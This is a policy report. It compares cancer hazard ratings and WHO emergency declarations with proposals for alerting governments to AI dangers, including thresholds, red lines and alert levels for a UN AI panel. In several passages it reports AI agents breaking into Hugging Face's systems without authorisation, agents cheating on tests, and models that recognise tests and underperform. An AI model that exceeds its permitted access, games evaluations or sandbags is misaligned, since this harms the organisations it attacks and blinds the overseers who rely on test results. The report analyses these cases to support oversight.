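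Proposition 65 was not at issue in *Durnell*, but the ruling probably makes it harder for any state to require a cancer warning on a pesticide label. Bayer, Monsanto's parent company, expects the ruling to end most of the remaining lawsuits, according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*. EPA's view is therefore now decisive for the label. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) notes that the agency has consistently found that glyphosate is not a carcinogen. But that does not settle the science, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that EPA had not adequately supported its conclusion on cancer and threw out that part of the agency's decision.

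IARC still rates glyphosate as Group 2A, and it remains legal to sell in the United States. Monsanto has stopped using it in Roundup for home gardens, which suggests that the lawsuits changed what the company sells even though the warning never appeared.

### Does a hazard category mislead?

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, accuses the monograph programme of confusing the public, lacking transparency, reviewing the evidence incompletely, having conflicts of interest and lacking independent peer review. The council's members sell many of the products that IARC rates, so it has a financial reason to discredit the ratings. The complaint about conflicts of interest is also hard to reconcile with IARC's rule excluding conflicted scientists from the rating, although IARC may not always apply that rule well.

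A stronger objection is that the categories themselves mislead. IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance and that "probably" only marks stronger evidence than "possibly". In ordinary English, both words express probability. Readers misunderstand the IPCC's terms even when a table of percentages is available, so few are likely to guess that "probably carcinogenic" doesn't express a probability. Someone who hears that a weedkiller is probably carcinogenic will naturally think she will probably get cancer if she uses it.

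IARC replies that it must name hazards even where the risk seems low, because many people may be exposed to small amounts and because nobody knows how large the exposure is in many populations. These are good reasons to publish hazard assessments. If an agent gives cancer to one exposed person in 100,000 and 500 million people are exposed, it causes 5,000 cancers, which a government might well want to prevent. If IARC waited for exact exposure figures, countries that cannot afford to measure exposure would also get no warning.

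But this argument supports assessing hazards and does not address the complaint about wording. IARC could keep its groups and describe them differently, for example as "strong evidence" or "limited evidence" that an agent can cause cancer. Few readers would then mistake the strength of the evidence for the size of the danger. IARC would lose some continuity with older monographs, and laws that refer to the present groups would need updating.

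The same problem could arise if the UN panel sorted AI risks into groups. A government might pass a law requiring safeguards for every system in the highest group, and the panel could not prevent it. The panel would then need to state, beside each group, whether the grouping reflected the strength of the evidence, the probability of harm or its severity.

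## The World Health Organization: declaring an emergency by fixed criteria

The Director-General of WHO can declare an international emergency and then recommend what governments should do about it. Neither IARC nor the UN's AI panel has this power. It comes from the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after an epidemic of the lung disease SARS. The regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's online overview, *International Health Regulations*.

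The formal name for such an emergency is a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define it as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

### From a suspicious illness to a declaration

Suppose that doctors find ten patients with severe pneumonia and cannot identify the cause. Their government must assess the event with a "decision instrument" in Annex 2 of the regulations, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). One unexpected case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza is enough to require a report. For other events, officials answer four questions:

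1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. The pneumonia is unusual because its cause is unknown, and if a nurse has also caught it, that counts under the annex as a sign of serious impact. The government must then notify WHO even if no patient has died or crossed a border.

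WHO can also act on other reports, such as news stories. It must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must reply within 24 hours. If the government then refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share its information with other countries. Governments changed "may" to "should" when they amended the regulations in 2024. The UN's AI panel has no such power.

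The Director-General next consults the affected government. If they still disagree after 48 hours about whether there is an emergency, he must seek an Emergency Committee's advice before making the final decision. He chooses its members from a list of experts, and they should include at least one nominated by the affected country. That country can present its case but cannot postpone the meeting.

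| Step | Who takes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the four questions | The affected government | Mostly science, but the fourth question concerns trade and politics |
| Notifying WHO | The affected government | Obeying a legal duty |
| Advising on an emergency | The Emergency Committee | Science, plus a judgement about what counts as "extraordinary" |
| Declaring an emergency | The Director-General | A decision that weighs the advice against other information |
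| Recommending measures | The Director-General | Value judgements about health, trade and freedom of movement |
| Adopting measures | Each government | A political decision |

The criteria are fixed but set no numerical thresholds, so two experts can agree on every case count and still disagree about whether an event is extraordinary.

The recommendations that follow a declaration are "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Governments may adopt stricter measures. They must give WHO their reasons if those measures stop or delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, but they do not have to give reasons for doing nothing.

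### COVID-19: the alarm and the month after it

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January.

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. WHO had counted fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. Several members thought it too early for a declaration, "given its restrictive and binary nature", and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency.

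By 30 January there were more than 7,800 confirmed cases, partly because China was testing more people. Fewer than 100 were outside China, but these were spread across 18 countries, and in a few of those countries the virus had passed from person to person. The committee now agreed that this was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day.

The members who disagreed on 23 January had the same data but differed over how much evidence of international spread they needed before raising an alarm. Richard Rudner said scientists cannot avoid this choice. The committee could not do as Richard Jeffrey recommended and report only a probability, because it had to advise for or against a declaration.

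WHO advised governments on 30 January not to restrict travel or trade. The United States still barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and Australia took a similar step. Many governments did much less at home. In the United States, the first official test kits were faulty, and regulators did not make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. South Korea authorised a commercial test on 4 February. Both governments had received the same warning, so South Korea must have been much better prepared for other reasons.

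WHO's member states asked for an independent review, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* in May 2021. Its co-chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The review found that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, which means the committee's hesitation probably delayed the declaration by eight days. It also found that most governments then lost February, when they could still have contained the virus, by waiting to see what would happen.

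On 11 March, when there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. Many governments closed schools and borders in the following days. The declaration of 30 January had legal force under the regulations, but the word "pandemic" did not at the time. This suggests that governments respond more to a word their voters understand than to a legal category, though pictures of already overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy may have influenced them more than either announcement.

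### Declaring without the committee's support

In 2022 the viral disease mpox spread in many countries where it had been rare. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in June. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's agreement. By then WHO had received reports of more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and five deaths.

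The members who opposed the declaration pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and nearly all cases were among men who have sex with men, whom an alarm might stigmatise. Those in favour stressed that the disease was spreading in new ways and would probably keep spreading. When Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, WHO had counted more than 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The two sides never agreed on how severe a disease must be to justify an alarm, so supporters can cite the number of cases and opponents the number of deaths.

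Because the Director-General has the final say, the WHO could still reach a decision when its committee was divided. The UN's AI panel has no equivalent official. If its members split nine to six on whether a danger was urgent, nobody could settle the question, but they could publish the split, which would give governments more information than saying nothing.

Tedros went further in May 2026, when Ebola disease broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Laboratories confirmed on 15 May that the cause was Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no approved vaccine, and WHO announced an emergency on 17 May. The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports that Tedros told governments he was the first Director-General to declare one before convening a committee. The regulations seem to allow this if the affected governments agree, and both the Congolese and Ugandan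 health ministers had been consulted. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee met on 19 May and supported him.

WHO's announcement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gave the Director-General's evidence for each part of the legal definition. There were eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. He acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak, because when most samples test positive, testing has probably reached only a fraction of the infected.

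An AI panel could follow this model even without the power to declare anything. It could list in advance the features that would make a danger deserve urgent attention, then give the evidence for each one when an incident occurs. Readers could see where the evidence was weak. WHO also corrected its announcement openly when a second test was negative for a case it had reported as confirmed in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. It replaced the sentence on the same day and printed the old wording below.

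The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. In August the committee called its growth "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Uganda, by contrast, had found no new cases after 16 July. During the West African epidemic of 2014, WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency after scientists identified Ebola there. In 2026 it took two days. The comparison suggests that a fast declaration does little good where health workers cannot safely reach patients, though nobody knows how many would have died after a slower one.

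### Why governments hesitate to report

An alarm can hurt the country that reports a disease. Scientists in South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The next government to find a dangerous variant may therefore wait for more evidence before reporting it.

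WHO tries to reduce the penalty. In May 2026 it thanked the Congolese and Ugandan governments for their frankness and wrote that "No country should close its borders or place any restrictions on travel and trade". It argued that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings, where nobody can screen them. But WHO cannot enforce this advice, and a minister who leaves the border open risks being blamed personally if the disease arrives.

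AI companies face a similar problem. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and soon had to answer a subpoena from California's attorney general. Governments have good reasons to investigate such cases, but a company that expects an investigation after every report has a motive to report less. Confidential reporting, which pilots have, is one way to weaken that motive.

The health regulations already use confidentiality in this way. When a government notifies WHO of an event, WHO generally may not share the information with all other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few other conditions. Early reports therefore do a government less harm than a public alarm would, but other countries may learn of the danger later.

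Critics also object that the declaration is all-or-nothing. The committee on an earlier Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo advised against a declaration at three meetings before supporting one in July 2019. Until then, the only official message to governments was that the epidemic was not an international emergency, which a busy official could easily take to mean that it was not serious.

### The new "pandemic emergency"

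Governments proposed many changes to the regulations after COVID-19, and WHO's *Reference document* (2023) sets them beside the comments of a review committee. The United States proposed an intermediate alert for events that did not meet the criteria for an emergency. Governments did not adopt one. Instead, the 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four more conditions:

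1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

Experts can investigate the first three conditions. The fourth is a judgement about what governments should do, so anyone who declares a pandemic emergency is also recommending action. The UN's AI panel could not use a definition like this without breaking its mandate.

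The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, binding any country that had not objected within ten months. According to WHO, they apply to 182 of the 196 countries. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, reported that the United States formally rejected them.

No Director-General appears to have declared a pandemic emergency by late November 2026. Tedros found in May that the Ebola epidemic did not meet the definition of a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed. In November WHO renewed the ordinary emergency. The epidemic has killed thousands, but it is still overwhelmingly in one country.

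The new level would not have helped the committee of January 2020, which wanted a way to express concern before it was ready to declare an emergency. Governments then did little after the formal declaration, and the new level may help with that problem because the word "pandemic" got their attention in March 2020. For now, it triggers few legal duties beyond those of an ordinary emergency. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO members adopted in 2025 but that still needs ratification, would add some, including a plan for manufacturers to make a share of their vaccines and medicines available to WHO.

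### Have graded alerts worked better?

There is little evidence, and it does not clearly favour grades. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO used a scale of six phases and announced the highest, phase 6, in June. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how ill it made people, so phase 6 sounded more frightening than the disease turned out to be for most patients. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO announced phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. As with California's cancer warnings, somebody else had attached an expensive consequence to an expert rating. A 2011 review found the phases needlessly complicated, and WHO later replaced them.

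In early 2020, WHO also used a graded scale, rating the risk from the new coronavirus separately for China, the region and the world. It rated the worldwide risk as high in late January, after mistakenly giving it as moderate in three daily reports, and raised it to very high on 28 February. Grades can make a message more precise without giving governments a reason to listen, and those that ignored the emergency declaration mostly ignored these ratings too.

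The recommendations of May 2026 used grades differently, giving different advice to countries at different levels of risk. WHO assessed the risk as very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and for the countries bordering either one, and low for all others. Kenya, which borders Uganda, and Nigeria, which borders neither country, later had cases. The Nigerian cases are consistent with a low rating, but an official who had read "low" as "safe" would have been unprepared. WHO reduced this danger by also telling low-risk countries how to prepare for sick travellers. A rating is more useful with advice attached, but the UN's AI panel could supply only the rating.

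### False alarms and late alarms

Anyone who sets a trigger has to choose between a sensitive one, which produces false alarms, and a demanding one, which misses real emergencies or catches them late.

The four questions in Annex 2 can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that governments assess 1,000 events, of which 100 would become serious international outbreaks and 900 would fade away. Suppose also that each question has an 80 per cent chance of a "yes" for a dangerous event and a 30 per cent chance for a harmless one, and that the answers are independent of each other.

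| "Yes" answers needed | Dangerous events missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 684 |
| Two (the actual rule) | 3 | 313 |
| Three | 18 | 75 |
| Four | 59 | 7 |

If the rule requires two "yes" answers, for example, a dangerous event is missed only if it gets none, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, or exactly one, which has a probability of 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or 2.56 per cent. The total is about 3 in 100.

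Which rule in the table is best depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous event than to raise a false alarm, and science alone cannot settle that. If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, requiring two answers does harm equal to 3 × 50 + 313 = 463 false alarms, less than any other rule. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, requiring three answers is best, with harm equal to 165 false alarms. Governments made this value judgement when they agreed on two answers in the regulations.

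A strict trigger also delays the alarms it does raise, because evidence takes time to accumulate. If cases double every six days, waiting for 800 cases instead of 100 takes three more doublings, or 18 days.

How strict a trigger should be depends on what happens once it is met. A confidential report to WHO does little harm if it proves to be a false alarm, so governments can tolerate hundreds of them, and two yes answers are a reasonable threshold. A public declaration may reduce a country's tourism and exports, so a stricter test makes sense. Since 2005 the regulations have set a lower threshold for notifying WHO than for declaring an emergency publicly. Researchers who suggest alert levels for AI have to make the same choice with much less evidence about how often a worrying incident leads to a serious one.

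## Proposals to alert governments when AI crosses a threshold

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency when a disease meets criteria that governments agreed on in advance. Governments have no such arrangement for AI, though several groups have proposed one. The proposals differ over who would set the threshold, who would check whether AI had crossed it, and what governments would then have to do.

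### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief on AI agents, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to test frontier models, the most advanced AI models, before release and to accept independent evaluation. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help.

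News reports made the call sound larger and firmer than it was. dpa-AFX described a declaration by 22 countries indicating that an independent supervisory body "needs to be set up". According to the Finnish presidency's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Guterres was more accurate in a post that appears in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He kept the call's word "explore" and did not mention a number of countries.

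The leaders did not specify a threshold or say who would measure it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that governments would have to negotiate those details and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Without the United States and China, governments could meet about a dangerous model but would have little influence over the company that made it.

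Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek article based on an interview with Politico. But he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea only because of its link to the UN. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and report to a board of 35 governments, which decides how to respond. This is a useful model for separating findings from decisions, but the inspectors also have a physical quantity to measure. For example, they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might be able to build a bomb. No comparable quantity exists for AI, because a model's abilities depend on the tools it has and on how hard the testers try.

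### Follow-up to the end of November

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They wanted frontier models to start out disconnected from outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

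Bengio told reporters in July that scientists can take part in policy debates outside the panel. Still, he has now endorsed a particular standard. If the panel's next brief examines containment, a company that dislikes the findings can point out that a co-chair had already endorsed a remedy.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a text that the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain and France took part this time. The signatories committed to early warning systems and saw value in using the same classes of incident. They also wanted to share information on serious incidents and on "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could let governments learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. But they agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism "would help, and what its scope could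 be".

The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The French group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by 23 November (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

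Macron was speaking at the AI safety summit in Barbados, where Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She presumably meant the Finnish and Norwegian call. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the summit's closing text was a political appeal and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

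Neither Stubb and Støre nor the Paris signatories mentioned the UN panel in their texts. If governments create a new institution, they will have to decide whether it should use the panel's findings or employ its own experts.

### Earlier proposals for thresholds and red lines

In April 2025, before governments had settled the panel's mandate, Morse and colleagues suggested that it include a working group on AI capabilities and risks. The group could agree on a definition of risk and offer "possible thresholds" for evaluating capabilities. If two-thirds of its members approved, it could also publish special reports on urgent topics as preliminary drafts before the main committee finished its review. The mandate the General Assembly later gave the panel includes thematic briefs but does not mention thresholds.

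A group of countries had already agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on thresholds for severe AI risks, The Next Web (2024) reported. The 27 countries and the EU listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* included the United States but not China. They agreed that severe risks could arise if a frontier model could "meaningfully" help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, but they did not specify how much help is meaningful.

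At the same summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". Each company sets its own threshold, tests its own models and decides what to do if one crosses it. A company can also raise its threshold when a profitable model gets close to it. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, it was unclear how anyone would hold the companies to account.

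Red lines are stricter than thresholds because they mark things that AI systems, or the people who build them, must never do. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Hugging Face incident shows how hard such a line is to apply. OpenAI's agents broke in without human direction, but whether the damage was serious depends on which harms one counts. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, in a campaign that CeSIA helped to organise. In late November Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on a common framework.

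### Alert levels and a duty to reply

An alert scale would let experts give graded warnings instead of choosing between an alarm and silence. Anthropic introduced such a scale in 2023, its "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels determine which safeguards the company must have in place, so they are standards it sets for itself. A scale for the UN panel could describe only the state of the evidence.

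The panel could also commit to publishing a brief whenever a specified event occurs. For example, it might promise to publish one within 60 days whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. This would be realistic, since the panel published its September brief 62 days after OpenAI's announcement. The promise would bind only the panel. Governments would also learn more from the timing of briefs, because they would know that the panel had followed a rule instead of picking a subject that interested its members.

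These proposals would not require governments to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a model for such a requirement. It investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The UN panel makes no recommendations, so governments would reply to its findings instead. A government could say whether it accepted a finding, and either what it planned to do or why it planned to do nothing.

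The General Assembly could not legally force its members to reply, because its resolutions on such matters are not binding, but it can schedule its own meetings. Under a resolution of April 2022, its president must convene a meeting within ten working days whenever a permanent member of the Security Council casts a veto. A similar rule requiring a meeting after a thematic brief would be a modest step, and it would make a government's silence public. The 2027 review of the panel's terms of reference would be a good time to adopt the rule.

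Many governments could do little after replying to an alert. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A duty to reply within days would be pointless for a government with nobody to assess the danger.

| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | Who must act | Could the UN panel adopt it now? |
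|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Governments, by meeting | No, a new institution needs a new decision by governments |
| Oxford plan, 2025 | Experts suggest several | Existing evaluators, such as national safety institutes | Nobody | Partly, by comparing thresholds without choosing one |
| Red lines, 2024 and 2025 | Governments | Not settled | Governments and companies | No, but it could report how close systems are to a line |
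| Company frameworks, 2024 | Each company | Mostly the company | The company | No, but it could assess published frameworks |
| Scientists' letter, 2026 | A new international body | Not settled | Companies | No, but it could use the registry |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | The signatories, who have not yet agreed on classes of incident | Companies, evaluators and governments | The signatories, by sharing information | No, but it could use what they publish |
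| Alert scale | The panel | The panel, from published evidence | Nobody | Probably, if the levels carry no advice |
| Duty to reply | Not needed, since a brief would be the trigger | Nobody | Governments | No, the General Assembly would have to add it |

### One finding in four forms

According to Global Issues, the panel found that the incident "provides no assurance" that people can reliably keep AI agents under control, particularly as agents become more capable. The panel could present this finding to governments in several forms. The wording and the scale in the table are invented.

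| Form | Possible wording | Value judgement it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finding | "People stopped the agents in the 2026 incident. This does not show that people could stop more capable agents." | The subject deserves governments' attention |
| Graded finding | The same, with "high confidence", followed by "Present methods would fail against more capable agents (limited evidence, low agreement)." | How much evidence is enough, and that a poorly understood danger is serious enough to report |
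| Conditional | "If governments want people to be able to stop more capable agents, the 2026 outcome is not a sufficient reason to rely on present methods." | Keeping that ability is an aim worth considering |
| Alert level | "Level 2 of 4: agents have caused an incident outside a test, and people have stopped them." | How serious each level is and where to draw the lines |

One successful test is weak evidence that a method of stopping AI agents is reliable, because a method that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a 5 per cent chance of working the first time. To rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the method fails more than one time in ten, testers would need 29 successes in a row (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). Even that result would apply only to agents like the ones tested, and more capable agents might behave differently.

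Grading helps because two claims of very different strength are easy to confuse. Experts can be highly confident that one success proves little while knowing almost nothing about whether present methods would fail. Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher who did not sign the October letter, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA. He could accept that one success proves little and still reject the claim that present methods would fail. A busy minister might see "high confidence" beside a sentence about losing control and conclude that the experts expect it to happen. Stating the two claims separately, as in the table, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

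The conditional is the clearest way to tell a government what the finding means for its policy, but it needs an aim. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call supplied one when they wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The call is a better source for the aim than resolution 79/325, which only lists human oversight as a subject for discussion. The panel could address the conditional to "governments that have committed themselves to human control of AI". The call is therefore useful to the panel even if governments never create the new institution. However, its signatories represent only 20 of 193 countries and neither of the two that lead in AI.

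The alert level suits this finding worst. "Level 2 of 4" sounds moderate and might reassure an official, when the point of the finding was that nobody should feel reassured. The scale ranks what has happened, but the finding is about how little anyone knows about what comes next. The panel could add a second grade for the strength of the evidence, but officials would then have to combine two scales. An alert level would work better for a finding about accumulating events, such as agents from several more companies breaking into outside systems.

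### Is a threshold a standard in disguise?

Choosing a threshold that triggers a meeting requires a value judgement, even though a company that crosses it breaks no rule. Governments might agree to meet once a model can break into 50 per cent of the networks in a test, or wait until it can break into 90 per cent. As with the number of "yes" answers in the health regulations, the choice depends on how much worse a late alarm is than a false one.

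Others can also turn a threshold into a rule after experts publish it, as California did with cancer ratings. This could happen quickly with AI. Two weeks after the signatories voluntarily adopted the Paris principles, Macron argued in his message to the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to them. If governments had a threshold for calling a meeting, someone would probably propose refusing licences to any model above it.

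This argument rules out red lines chosen by the panel, since a red line is a standard by definition. It is weaker against thresholds chosen by governments. The IPCC did not decide that 1.5 °C was the right limit, but it could still report when warming would probably reach it. The UN panel could similarly report how close models are to a threshold that governments have set.

The Seoul wording is too vague for that, because the panel would have to decide what "meaningfully" means and would in effect be setting the threshold. It could avoid this by reporting results against several levels, for example that two models had passed at 50 per cent and none at 90 per cent, so that governments could see what each choice would imply. Morse and colleagues' phrase "possible thresholds", in the plural, fits this approach. The objection therefore limits how the panel should use thresholds but does not rule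 them out.

### Can anyone measure the crossing in time?

The panel reviews existing research and cannot inspect laboratories, so it would depend on other people's tests. Those testers need permission to examine models before release. In October the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, CNA reported. If an international threshold had relied on the institute's tests during the block, an American model could have crossed it before release without the institute knowing.

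The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help the panel more than any other promise made that autumn, because the panel could compare results across companies without new powers. But leaving out sensitive findings is a serious limit. Results on biological weapons and cyberattacks are the most relevant to a threshold, and companies and governments have good reasons to keep them secret. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

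Capability measures also go out of date quickly. The first Key Update reported growth in task length that amounts to a doubling roughly every four and a half months. Task length was about two hours in October 2025, so at that pace AI would reach a threshold of 16 hours in about 13 months. Governments took about a year to get from the first paper on the UN panel to appointing its members. AI could therefore pass a threshold while governments were still negotiating it.

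The tests have also become less reliable. A model that cheats, as OpenAI's agents did, looks more capable than it is, while a model that recognises a test and underperforms looks less capable. A threshold based on scores could therefore lead to both false alarms and missed dangers.

Thresholds based on events avoid most of these problems, because an unauthorised break-in by an AI agent remains just as significant when models improve. But the alarm comes only after the harm has started, and only if somebody reports it. A sensible system would use events to trigger notices, and would also define capability thresholds in general terms while experts replace the tests every year. Governments do something similar under the ozone treaty when they tighten a limit without writing a new treaty.

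### Attacks on the panel, and the meaning of silence

A government that dislikes an alarm could retaliate by withholding money from the panel or opposing its members' reappointment, without disputing any of its findings. Scientific panels lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific credibility are out of balance, according to a CFR analysis by Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations.

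Publishing the criteria for an alarm in advance would give the panel some protection, because critics would have to explain which criterion the evidence failed to meet. That would not protect it from a determined government. The United States left WHO in January 2026, citing its handling of COVID-19 among other reasons, even though WHO had followed criteria that governments had agreed. But a central American complaint was that WHO had been too slow and too deferential to China, so staying quiet would not have been safer.

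A panel's silence also influences governments. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If the panel would warn about 60 per cent of real dangers and raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of those that are not real, its silence should reduce her estimate to 10 per cent. If the panel cannot see inside the laboratories, it might warn about only 15 per cent of real dangers, and with the same false alarm rate its silence should reduce her estimate only to about 19 per cent. She can't tell how much the panel's silence should reassure her unless she knows how much it could check.

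An alert scale would make officials more likely to mistake the panel's silence for good news, because an unchanged level looks like a judgement that nothing has changed. The panel can address this problem now without a new resolution. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and at each briefing they could list the dangers the panel looked for and the evidence it could not obtain. If they said that no outsider had examined how companies test agents under reduced safeguards, officials would know not to take the panel's silence on that subject as reassurance.
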